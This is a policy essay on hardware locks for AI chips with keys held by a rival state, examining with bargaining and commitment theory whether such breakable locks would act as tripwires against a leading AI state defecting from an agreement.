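# Breakable locks on AI chips as tripwires against a leading AI state's defection

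## Locks on AI chips and the problem they are meant to solve

Companies train and run the most capable AI systems in data centres, on very large numbers of specialised processors usually called AI chips. A chip lock is a mechanism in or around such a chip that stops it, or limits what it can run, unless it has a valid cryptographic authorisation. Many proposals leave the authorising key with the chip's maker or the maker's own government, but some would give a key to a foreign government. Under these proposals, the state ahead in AI (the leader) would build its chips to require a signature from the state that fears it (the rival). The leader would in effect pledge part of its computing power as security for an agreement, such as one that caps the size of new AI systems.

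The leader could probably defeat the lock eventually, because it keeps the chips in its own buildings and employs people who know how to take them apart. The worth of its pledge therefore depends on how visible a breach would be, how long it would take, and what the rival could do in the meantime. Scholars of war have studied for decades, without AI in mind, why a state would consider such an arrangement at all.

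### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always a division of it that both would prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. In his starting model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so a state that would win with probability p can expect p(1 − d) from a war. Its opponent can concede that much and still be better off by d than if it had fought. A deal therefore exists as long as each side knows the other's strength. But the two sides may have no way to hold each other to it, since no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements.

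The gap matters most when power is shifting. A state that is weak today but rising can keep the peace only by promising its stronger neighbour a good share of what comes later. Once it has risen, it has reason to break that promise, and according to Powell it is certain to want to if the shift is large and fast enough. The neighbour can foresee this and may choose to fight while it is still stronger, although both would do better if the promise held.

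Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, states the condition for a model with two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and later, δ the weight that the declining state gives to the later period, and c the cost of a war to the declining state. Peace breaks down if

p₂ > ((1 + δ)/δ) · p₁ + ((1 − δ)/δ) · c

For a declining state that cares equally about both periods (δ = 1), this condition becomes p₂ > 2p₁, meaning that the rising state's chance of winning must more than double. Suppose it goes from 30 to 70 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it expects 70 per cent of the prize in each period, for a total of 1.4 minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize today and, once it is weaker, 0.3 minus the cost of war tomorrow, for a total of 1.3 minus that cost. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now,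 even if the rising state offers it the whole prize today.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a United States that pulls far ahead in AI. They describe the fear that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes against all other states and keep that position. They think it far from clear that AI could deliver such an advantage, though a government does not need proof to be alarmed by the possibility. The writers they draw on disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack would be.

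Patell and Guest explain why ordinary reassurance works badly here. A sum that would hurt to forfeit today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Reputation may matter less to a state that no longer needs partners. The officials who made the promise may be gone, or have changed their minds, by the time it has to be kept. But a rival that is unsure whether the leader will ever gain such power, or would abuse it, may need only partial reassurance to refrain from acting against the leader.

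Chadefaux added that states bargain over power as well as over territory and money. A rising state can give up some sources of its future strength, for example by withdrawing troops from a border, scrapping a class of missile or accepting a demilitarised zone. In his model, if the two sides can trade such capabilities, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. He lists conditions under which this result fails: third parties, domestic politics, and assets that serve both prosperity and power, so that surrendering them would also reduce prosperity. AI chips are plainly assets of this kind.

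The model also assumes that a surrendered capability stays surrendered until the next round of bargaining. A state that locks its chips still has them, unlike a state that sends its missiles away, so a breakable lock is a weaker pledge than the one described in the theorem. Those who see the lock as a tripwire and those who see it as a formality disagree about how much weaker it is.

### Why the pledge would be in hardware

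AI development also depends on data, algorithms and trained models, and a state could in principle pledge any of these. But they are information, so a government that handed over or deleted a model could keep a copy, and nobody could show that it had not. Chips are physical objects that the leader cannot duplicate at will.

In the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, computer scientist Ansari (2026) gives the usual three reasons for governing AI through computing power. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. States can deny others access to advanced chips. And engineers can count the operations a chip performs, which gives a rough measure of what it could have produced.

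The supply chain also makes locks easier to introduce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few firms dominate it, including TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in chip design and ASML in lithography machines. The paper also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. Locking only these chips would not affect phones, cars or almost all other products that use chips.

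None of this is permanent, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Ansari also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models were well short of the frontier, but if the method scales, locked data centres would cover a shrinking share of what a determined leader could do.

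### How a lock with a foreign-held key would work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public circuit design. It uses public-key cryptography, in which a private key produces signatures and a matching public key can only check them. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be spread across each chip, each responsible for an essential operation such as addition or data routing. The designer permanently wires the authoriser's public key into every block. For a lock with a foreign-held key, the rival would be an authoriser and would keep its private key at home.

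The cycle then runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against its public key. If the two match, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
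5. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block halts its part of the chip, until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Because the chip stores only a public key, an attacker who reads its contents learns nothing that would help forge a licence. The chip is also off by default. Petrie chose this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip whose owner controls every wire leading to it. The rival can shut down the leader's chips by ceasing to sign licences, without needing access to the leader's data centre.

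The size of each licence determines how long the chips keep running after that. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, long enough for the chips to keep running through a broken connection and, if necessary, for people to carry requests and licences by hand on storage devices. On Petrie's illustrative figures elsewhere in the paper (a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, two licences per block per day), the rival, which holds the keys, would sign about two billion licences a day. Even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

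A chip without a licence need not stop working entirely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "baseline ruleset" to which a chip could fall back. The chip might still work in clusters too small to be dangerous, or run particular models that the parties had approved in advance. Ansari mentions a related scheme that would cut a processor to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. A generous fallback makes the pledge easier to accept, because the rival could no longer switch off hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories, but it also gives the rival less to withhold.

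Whether the lock constrains the leader depends on how many signatures the chip requires. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that any one of several governments could issue, and licences that all of them, or a majority, must sign. If one signature is enough and the leader can supply it, the rival's key constrains nothing. The pledge binds the leader only if the rival's signature is required, which gives the rival a veto over the leader's computing. The rival could use that veto to extort as well as to enforce, and this problem has no cryptographic solution. If the rival lost or destroyed its key, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie and colleagues suggest keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places.

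### Licences, rulesets and reports

Under an expiring operating licence of the kind just described, the rival that holds the key can decline to renew for any reason or none. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a mutual version in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing. They do not expect the blocs to use this power often. Its purpose would be to give the trailing state some leverage to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

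A ruleset encodes the terms of the agreement in the chip. A guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor between the AI chip and the outside world, would block any computation that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose, a set of major states acts as approvers, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules by declining to update. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the current one. This avoids a shutdown and prevents any single approver from using the threat of one to extract concessions.

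Under such a ruleset, the rival cannot switch off the leader's chips at will, and the leader cannot rewrite the rules alone. A leader that can make its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the mechanism, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be gradual enough for others to react. Another problem is that the processor has to determine from technical data alone whether a computation is forbidden, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism could also refuse to sign any new version, leaving everyone bound except itself.

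Chips can also report without blocking anything. Under a monitoring-only agreement, the guarantee processor would keep signed records of the chip's work and combine them into a summary claim, such as that a given model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without disclosing how the model works. A forbidden training run would go ahead, but the other parties would learn of it, or notice that the reports had stopped, and respond by their own means. Some theory supports relying on monitoring alone. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his joint work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from deliberate military investment. In their model, such a shift leads to preventive war only if the rival is unsure whether the investment is taking place. When everyone can see the investment, the prospect of attack deters the state from making it.

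The three designs can share most of their hardware. A guarantee processor that can report a computation can usually block it too, and whoever controls its firmware decides which it does. Who signs firmware updates may therefore matter more to the leader's pledge than what the scheme is called.

### What possession of the chip allows

A chip lock has to work inside equipment that belongs to the party it restrains, whereas cryptography protects a message between two parties who each control their own equipment. The chip's owner can open the package, disturb the voltage as a circuit checks a signature, measure power consumption to infer secrets, or edit individual connections with a focused ion beam. According to Ansari, states with specialised semiconductor laboratories can do all of these things. A leading AI state may find it even easier to tamper with the chips' design or manufacture so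 that the lock never works as described.

Designers of these locks are fairly open about their limits. Petrie mainly considers defence against a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars. He calls defence against a nation-state that openly unlocks its chips the "ambitious" version of the problem. According to a RAND study that Ansari cites, the existing security features on Nvidia's H100 give it no protection from physical attack, because Nvidia built them for cloud customers who share a machine.

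Hardware is tamper-proof if no one can successfully interfere with it, and tamper-evident if interference is possible but can be detected afterwards, as with a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Petrie and colleagues describe an enclosure that would wipe the chip's secret keys when it detected an intrusion, and could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. They call the enclosure tamper-proof but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

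Ansari argues that locks meant to constrain states should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects declared nuclear sites but cannot physically prevent a government from diverting material. This seems right for the hardware, but it shifts the burden to inspectors, who must be present to see the evidence, and to governments, which must be ready to act on it.

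One proposal by Aarne and Petrie is directly relevant to a foreign-held key. Each bloc could design and build the enclosures for the *other* bloc's chips, so that the party with the most to lose from a breach makes the barrier. They would not do the same for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there could let the builder restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest instead running two processors in parallel, one from each bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ.

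### How far the technology has got

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspection are usable now. Meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches still need research, but they are among the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would rely on most.

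Ansari rates shared control by several states lowest of all, describing cryptographic approval of training runs by multiple parties as speculative and stating that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how the parties would manage their keys, who would sign, or what would happen if one party did not respond. A lock on the leader's chips with a key held by the rival is a form of shared control, so the published record contained no working example as of April 2026. Ansari relied on public documents and a single author's judgement, and acknowledges that classified or proprietary work may be further along.

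Some parts of such a lock are in commercial use. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip runs only signed firmware at startup and can attest to its configuration. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. In both cases the manufacturer holds the keys. Having a foreign government hold them instead would mostly require institutional changes, though physical security would also have to improve a great deal.

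Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors at the Center for a New American Security that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanism, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough of the chips in use to carry it. If work began in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could impose such a design because chip-making is concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. Even with a prompt start, there would be little time when enough chips carry the mechanism and chip-making is still concentrated.

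Cruder versions could come sooner. Petrie has also proposed a firmware off-switch that uses security hardware already on the chips, but it would have single points of failure that a skilled attacker could target. Petrie and colleagues imagine early systems that use seals, cameras and adapted network cards. If a leader and a rival reached an agreement in the next few years, it would probably have to rely on improvised systems like these, which are easier to break than anything in the design papers.

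### The political setting in late 2026

The best-known disputes over chip mechanisms concern the reverse arrangement, in which the United States would keep some control over chips it sells abroad. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to support location verification. This would not stop a chip from running, but Chinese officials took it as a sign of worse controls to come. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited the American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that they should never have kill switches either.

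If China held a key to American chips, Washington would have to accept in its own data centres the kind of foreign control that Beijing objects to in imported chips. Ansari expects many states to reject any scheme that lets a single power disable their chips remotely, and notes that schemes to divide that authority among several governments have only been sketched. The two governments now have a forum where they could raise the subject. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported that month in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The next exchange is due by November.

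## The case that a breakable lock still constrains its owner

A determined leader could break any lock that Washington and Beijing could agree on soon. The case for fitting one anyway starts with how easily a government could defect in secret without it. A government that has promised to cap its AI training runs can break that promise by privately ordering a few data-centre managers to run a different job. The work uses the same chips in the same buildings, so outsiders may learn nothing until the results appear.

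A lock with a foreign-held key adds to what the leader must do to defect. It must give up the rival's licences and do without the chips, disable the lock on a great many of them, or build new chips without a lock. Any of these takes time, involves many people and happens in buildings that only the leader controls, so the leader loses deniability and surprise. It also loses the use of much of its own fleet if licences lapse faster than its engineers can unlock chips. The lock then works as a tripwire, because it is too weak to stop the leader but breaking it is unmistakable and should bring a response.

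### The garrison in Berlin

The tripwire image comes from the Cold War, when the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was too small to defeat the Soviet and East German forces around it. *Tripped Up About Tripwires*, a War on the Rocks interview with Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, summarises the reasoning that the strategist Thomas Schelling made famous. He held that an attack on the city would have killed American soldiers, and that their deaths would have drawn the United States into the conflict. Reiter and Poast argue that Schelling was wrong about what small garrisons achieve.

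In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives a broader explanation, which does not depend on garrisons, of why a state may gain by having fewer choices. A commander who burns the bridge behind his troops can no longer retreat, so the enemy must plan for an opponent who can only fight. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law, where it means the point at which one party can still avoid a collision and the other cannot. When both sides dread a collision, he argues, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges the status quo in its favour and leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid it.

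A chip lock forces a leader that defects to make the first visible move. Without the lock, the rival has to discover the defection and then make that move itself, perhaps by accusing the leader on thin evidence.

After a breach, however, the rival must decide how to respond, and here the lock is a weaker tripwire than the Berlin garrison because breaking it kills nobody. A president whose soldiers had died in Berlin would have been under enormous pressure to act. The only nearly automatic response to a broken lock is for the rival to stop signing licences, so that the chips still locked run out of them. The rival would have to choose any further response deliberately, knowing the consequences it might have.

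The lock also differs from a burned bridge because the leader can restore the option it gave up. Schelling thought that deterrence usually failed because someone saw a loophole that the American government "hadn't closed against itself". A breakable lock leaves such a loophole, so defenders of the tripwire have to show that breaking the lock would be slow and conspicuous.

### What would have to be true of the chips

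A plain operating licence would not expose a secret order to defect, because it allows a chip to run without checking what the chip runs. A leader with a week's valid licences could spend the week on a forbidden training run without opening or altering a single chip, and would keep receiving licences as long as the rival suspected nothing. The tripwire argument therefore needs either a ruleset that blocks the forbidden job, so that the leader has to break something to run it, or reports to the rival on what the licensed chips are doing.

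The leader must also have few other chips to use. Aarne and Petrie point out that if only some data centres have the mechanism, anyone willing to break the rules openly could move the work to chips without it. Many recent chips would be unlocked when an agreement began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by a recall of some for refitting. They expect good coverage because a few large companies own most such chips, but they doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data centre exists.

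The leader could also make new chips without locks, but Aarne and Petrie think this would happen gradually enough for others to react. They add that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that governments could deliberately keep it that way. A leader that still depended on foreign suppliers would have to place orders that others could notice or refuse. But this protects the rival only if the leader finds it easier to build new chips than to unlock the old ones. If unlocking is quicker, the leader can avoid the years it takes to build a new factory.

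Ansari assesses how hard the chips are to unlock by asking which attacks can be repeated across many chips. A company that wants to avoid a fee or a reporting rule will mostly attack the software, and signed firmware is a reasonable defence against that. Well-funded private groups and states can also attack the chips physically, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to rewire thousands of them one by one.

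Ansari therefore sets a different standard for each kind of attacker. Against companies and private groups, the lock has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state, it only has to ensure that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later by examining chips, cutting samples open or comparing the chip register with the chips in the racks. Nuclear inspectors use the same tamper-evident standard, checking accounts of nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

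The claim about scale is an engineering judgement, and Ansari also identifies a kind of attack to which it doesn't apply. A backdoor added when a chip is designed, packaged or manufactured spreads through the whole production run. A leading state that had added one could unlock all the chips at once, without opening them or leaving marks.

An accidental flaw could have the same effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips appear unlikely to be robust, in part because most manufacturers do not have leading outside experts attack their designs before release. Correcting a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A rival that learned of such a flaw would have to either rely on a lock it knew was defective or ask the leader to scrap much of its fleet. Expecting a breach to be slow therefore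 means assuming that no shortcut works on every chip, which is the most doubtful technical premise in the argument.

Where unlocking requires work on each chip, technicians have to remove equipment, engineers have to alter it, and managers have to explain the missing capacity. Any of them might object or tell outsiders. Patell and Guest make a similar point about written rules for the government's own use of AI, which they expect to be a small but real deterrent to breaking a promise. But the people involved in unlocking may see the work as patriotic, and the more of it machines can do, the fewer people the leader has to trust.

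It should be fairly easy to tell who was responsible for a breach, because nobody else has access to thousands of the leader's chips. The leader could still blame a company or report the chips as lost, though Aarne and Petrie point out that reporting them lost is plausible only if some chips really go missing sometimes. The rival could also invent a breach as a pretext for withholding signatures, so a careful leader would want evidence that other governments could check.

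Detecting a breach depends on the inspections. A leader attempting a covert bypass would defeat the locks but keep requesting licences for chips that no longer needed them, so the rival's records would look normal. Only an examination of the chips, or of what they had been used for, could reveal the breach.

### When the chips go dark

Broken promises usually cost a state its reputation or invite retaliation, and both depend on what others decide to do. A lapsed licence costs the leader something at once. Suppose that the leader unlocks its chips at a steady rate and would need T days to unlock them all, and that the last licences run out L days after it starts. Suppose also that each chip returns to work as soon as its lock is gone. If T is greater than L, the leader loses the equivalent of

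(T − L)² / 2T

days of work by its whole fleet. If T is less than L, it loses nothing. For a leader that starts just after a renewal, and whose rival stops signing at once, the results are as follows.

| Time needed to unlock every chip | Loss with 7-day licences | Loss with 30-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | none |
| 30 days | 9 days of full output | none |
| 100 days | 43 days | 25 days |
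| 365 days | 176 days | 154 days |

The rates of work behind these figures are invented, but the way the figures change is informative. Long licences hurt the rival when unlocking takes weeks or months, and make little difference when it takes a year. If the rival takes ten days to notice the breach or to decide what to do, that delay counts as part of L. A leader that can unlock all its chips within one licence period loses no computing, however elaborate the lock.

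The leader could reduce its losses in other ways. It might need only a tenth of its fleet for the forbidden project, and could unlock those chips first. It could also build up a reserve of unused allowance if licences limited only computation, because an idle chip does not use up its allowance. Licences that also expired on a fixed date would prevent this.

The leader's losses would also be smaller if unlicensed chips fell back to running approved models instead of stopping altogether.

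### Between tying hands and foreclosure

Patell and Guest discuss two kinds of pledge that help classify the lock. A state ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty if it later breaks its word, as a leader does by making a promise in public. It gives a foreclosure guarantee when it makes breaking its word very difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest treat foreclosure as an especially strong form of tying hands, so a pledge can fall between the two.

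In the model of tying hands, a leader that has gained a decisive strategic advantage can exploit it or refrain. An aggressive leader gains V by exploiting it but suffers a penalty m for breaking its pledge, and it gains nothing by refraining. It therefore refrains only if m is at least as large as V. In the basic version of the model, an aggressive leader accepts the pledge as readily as a restrained one, because refusing would provoke the attack that both want to avoid. The rival therefore learns nothing about the leader's character from its willingness to accept a lock and has to rely on the size of m.

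By the same reasoning, money the leader spends developing locks reassures nobody. Patell and Guest call this a sunk cost. The money is gone whether or not the leader later keeps its word, and an aggressive leader would gladly spend it to avoid a preventive war.

Lapsed licences are part of m, along with any sanctions or retaliation. A tripwire should also make V harder to obtain. Patell and Guest's leader already has its advantage and can exploit it with certainty. If the leader must break the lock before gaining that advantage, and the rival has time to respond, the leader succeeds only with probability q and refrains if m is at least qV. If V is 100 and m is 20, the pledge fails when success is certain, but holds once the warning cuts the leader's chance of success to one in five or less. Critics reply that a leader with overwhelming power would have little to fear from a warning, so q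 would stay close to one.

Aarne and Petrie analyse the same incentive with a rough model of two blocs that have agreed to restrain AI development. They suppose that each bloc values winning an AI race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and that the first to defect has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. Even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in a renewed race could then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. On these numbers, the lock only has to ensure that the first defector gets no more than a small head start (the advantage it gains before the other side responds). They acknowledge that their model is simplistic, and a leader that valued dominance much more highly would need a far stronger deterrent.

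Real foreclosure would require much more. The rival would have to be confident that the leader's known AI systems could not or would not help to subdue it, that no unknown systems existed, and that the permitted systems would not help to build unrestricted successors. Patell and Guest consider all of this very hard to verify. They discuss hardware that would stop developers from creating particularly threatening capabilities, but systems without those capabilities could still do general research, and the leader might turn the results into weapons. A chip lock has the same gap, because the leader would keep anything it had designed before its chips were locked.

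The lock has more in common with escrow, in which a third party holds assets that their owner forfeits by breaking an agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave the chips in escrow indefinitely because it could still use them. Money held in escrow would have to be returned at some point, and an aggressive leader could wait for the repayment before breaking the commitment.

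With a foreign-held key, the chips stay at home and only the signature is abroad. Governments would probably accept this more readily than sending the chips away, but it is a weaker pledge because the leader needs only its own engineers to recover locked chips. To recover chips from escrow, the leader would have to take them by force before the host destroyed them. Patell and Guest think this would at least require it to attack the host and its main adversary at the same time.

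The rival can impose the lock's penalty by doing nothing, which is an advantage over most penalties. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. They warn that a penalty nobody can halt is dangerous if the alarm is false. With expiring licences, the rival can correct a false alarm by signing again, so the leader loses some days of computing but no hardware.

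### Locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

The United States faced a related problem in the early 1960s with its nuclear weapons in Europe. Some were on missiles in Italy and Turkey, and others were for allied aircraft kept ready to take off at short notice. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. The government wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon and a deranged individual from firing one.

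Kennedy ordered the locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), after a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

1. protect weapons from a lone "psychotic";
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
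4. ensure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

He told Kennedy that the available equipment could not fully guarantee the last of these. Such a guarantee would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

Wiesner nevertheless thought the existing equipment good enough for a crash programme. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. On bombs that were hard to refit, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs would be kept in safes that could destroy them. Wiesner expected this to "certainly deter unauthorized use" by troops who held the weapons in a crisis. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, covering both American and allied forces' weapons. It would cost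 about $23 million, and Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964.

These devices became known as permissive action links. The United States uses them to delay unauthorised use as well as to prevent it. Someone who seized a bomb would need time to defeat the lock, and American forces could use that time to recover or destroy the weapon. Officials who knew that a foreign power might eventually get past the lock still considered it worth installing. However, Wiesner's statement about deterrence was a forecast he made before anyone had fitted the equipment.

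The analogy between chip locks and permissive action links fails mainly because control is divided differently. The United States owned the weapons, chose the locks and kept the codes, while an ally or a mutinous unit would only have held the weapons. With a chip lock, the leader owns and holds the chips and probably helps to design the lock, while the rival has only a key. Patell and Guest add that permissive action links restrain individuals and not the military as a whole. They cite the precedent to support the idea that states can credibly lock certain weapons, but it offers no example of a lock on a government's own equipment restraining that government.

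The two cases also differ in an emergency. Wiesner assured Kennedy that headquarters could, if necessary, release the combination to the American officer in charge of a weapon, which would restore the previous state of readiness. A leader's generals would want a similar arrangement for chips they relied on in war, but a pledge to keep the chips locked would not constrain a leader that could release them on its own authority. The means of responding to a breach also differ, because American forces were in Europe beside the weapons, while a rival has no troops in the leader's data centres.

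AI chips are easier to protect than nuclear weapons in one respect. A permissive action link has to work on every weapon, because one stolen bomb would be a disaster. Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of chips, so a lock that fails on a few of them gives the leader very little. But Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and could then run the copy on unlocked chips.

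### Defection remains possible

Defenders of the lock as a tripwire do not claim that it prevents defection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but notes that they help detect violators without preventing tampering, so states need to pair them with enforcement. A leading state could still decide that defecting was worth the lost computing and the likely response, and succeed.

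The defenders claim only that the leader would have to start unlocking its chips while its rival could still act, and would know this when deciding whether to defect. That may be enough for a rival that needs reassurance for a limited time. Patell and Guest point out that a trailing state may expect to catch up in AI eventually, or gain some other strategic advantage, in which case restraint has to last only until then. If unlocking the chips took many months, the rival would have some of that time to respond, but if it took a weekend, the lock would reassure the rival very little beyond the leader's promise.

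## The case that an overwhelming leader would break the lock openly

A tripwire deters a leader only if the leader fears what will happen once the rival sees the breach. The main objection to the chip lock is that an overwhelming leader might no longer fear this. It would then not need to deceive inspectors or request licences for chips it had already unlocked. It could announce that it was leaving the agreement and send technicians into its data centres to remove the locks while the rival watched. This would in some ways be easier than a covert bypass, because the leader could use all its engineers and would not have to explain missing chips.

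The objection rests on the view, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that advanced AI will yield new weapons, and perhaps cyberattacks that could completely disable an opponent's means of retaliation. People who hold this view think that beyond some point the leader could keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, considers it plausible that, if AI improved fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against states with nuclear weapons.

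### Waiting until the penalty stops mattering

Patell and Guest call the central difficulty the power-shift problem. In their model, the leader makes its pledge, and the rival then decides whether to attack. The leader later obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. By then the rival has given up its chance to strike. An aggressive leader can therefore feign restraint until it has the advantage, then renege. Inspectors who visited its data centres in the meantime would find every lock intact.

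To deter the leader from breaking the lock openly, the penalty has to outweigh the gains from dominance at the time of the breach, when the leader is far stronger than it was when it signed the agreement. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties would keep pace with those gains. For assets held in escrow, they suggest raising the amount as the leader's economy grows, or using assets that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

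Computing power holds its value better than money in this respect. When licences lapse, the leader loses a share of its computing, which matters more as its economy and armed forces come to depend on AI. But the loss is temporary. In the earlier illustration, a leader that held seven-day licences and needed 100 days to unlock its chips lost 43 days of output. A government that expected to remain dominant for generations might well accept that loss.

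Patell and Guest find one case in which the rival could identify an aggressive leader in advance, which would make the rival safer. Suppose the leader fears that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival might develop equally powerful AI. If it fears this more than a preventive war, and if the penalty exceeds the gains from dominance by at least the losses from that war, it will refuse the pledge and fight, and the refusal would expose it. But a penalty equal to the gains from dominance would already deter an aggressive leader without this fear, and a rival that cannot impose that penalty cannot impose the larger one needed to expose a leader.

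### When the leader's aims change

A leader could also sign in good faith and later change its mind, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. A state's "type" in these models is its underlying character, here its appetite for dominance. Even officials who stay in office may want more power as more becomes attainable. Since no official has ever held power on this scale, a record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it. Rivals may therefore assume that the leader will seek dominance.

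Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Let a be the chance that a restrained leader will have turned aggressive by the time it can dominate. Let c be the cost to the rival of a war now, and B the cost to it of being at the leader's mercy later. The rival refrains from attacking only if

a ≤ c/B

If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of the leader turning aggressive above 20 per cent. A large enough penalty would make even an aggressive leader keep the agreement, so the rival could ignore the leader's aims. The power-shift problem makes such a penalty hard to arrange, which is why a change of aims is dangerous.

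A leading state might break a lock out of fear as well as ambition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, but it gives an example of how a frightened state might reason. In the example, the United States is about to build such a system and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that considers subjection to China as bad as human extinction will go ahead. If a chip lock stood in the way, it would break the lock and call this self-defence. Locks on the rival's chips might ease the fear if the leader trusted them.

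### Who could still punish a breach

International relations scholars call the damage to a government's reputation from breaking a public promise an audience cost, because it depends on people who heard the promise and can hold the government to it. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment, published in 2025, from which Takei concluded that such costs can make one state's assurances to another credible. A lock could raise these costs by making a breach public, but only if the audience can do something about the breach.

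Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by becoming less willing to trade with the offender, join its alliances or sign its treaties. These international audience costs matter as long as the offender expects to need those governments again. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not, and Patell and Guest think the costs could then become negligible.

The domestic audience may be no more reliable than the foreign one. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country appeared to gain from it. Voters might also lose the power to do so. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in control of a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign states. If those people no longer had to answer to courts, legislators or voters,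 the foreign and domestic audiences would lose their influence at about the same time.

Patell and Guest consider whether legislation could strengthen the domestic audience. If Congress had a larger part in decisions to use force, a president who ignored it would probably suffer more political damage. But an AI-enabled attack might fall outside such a law. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

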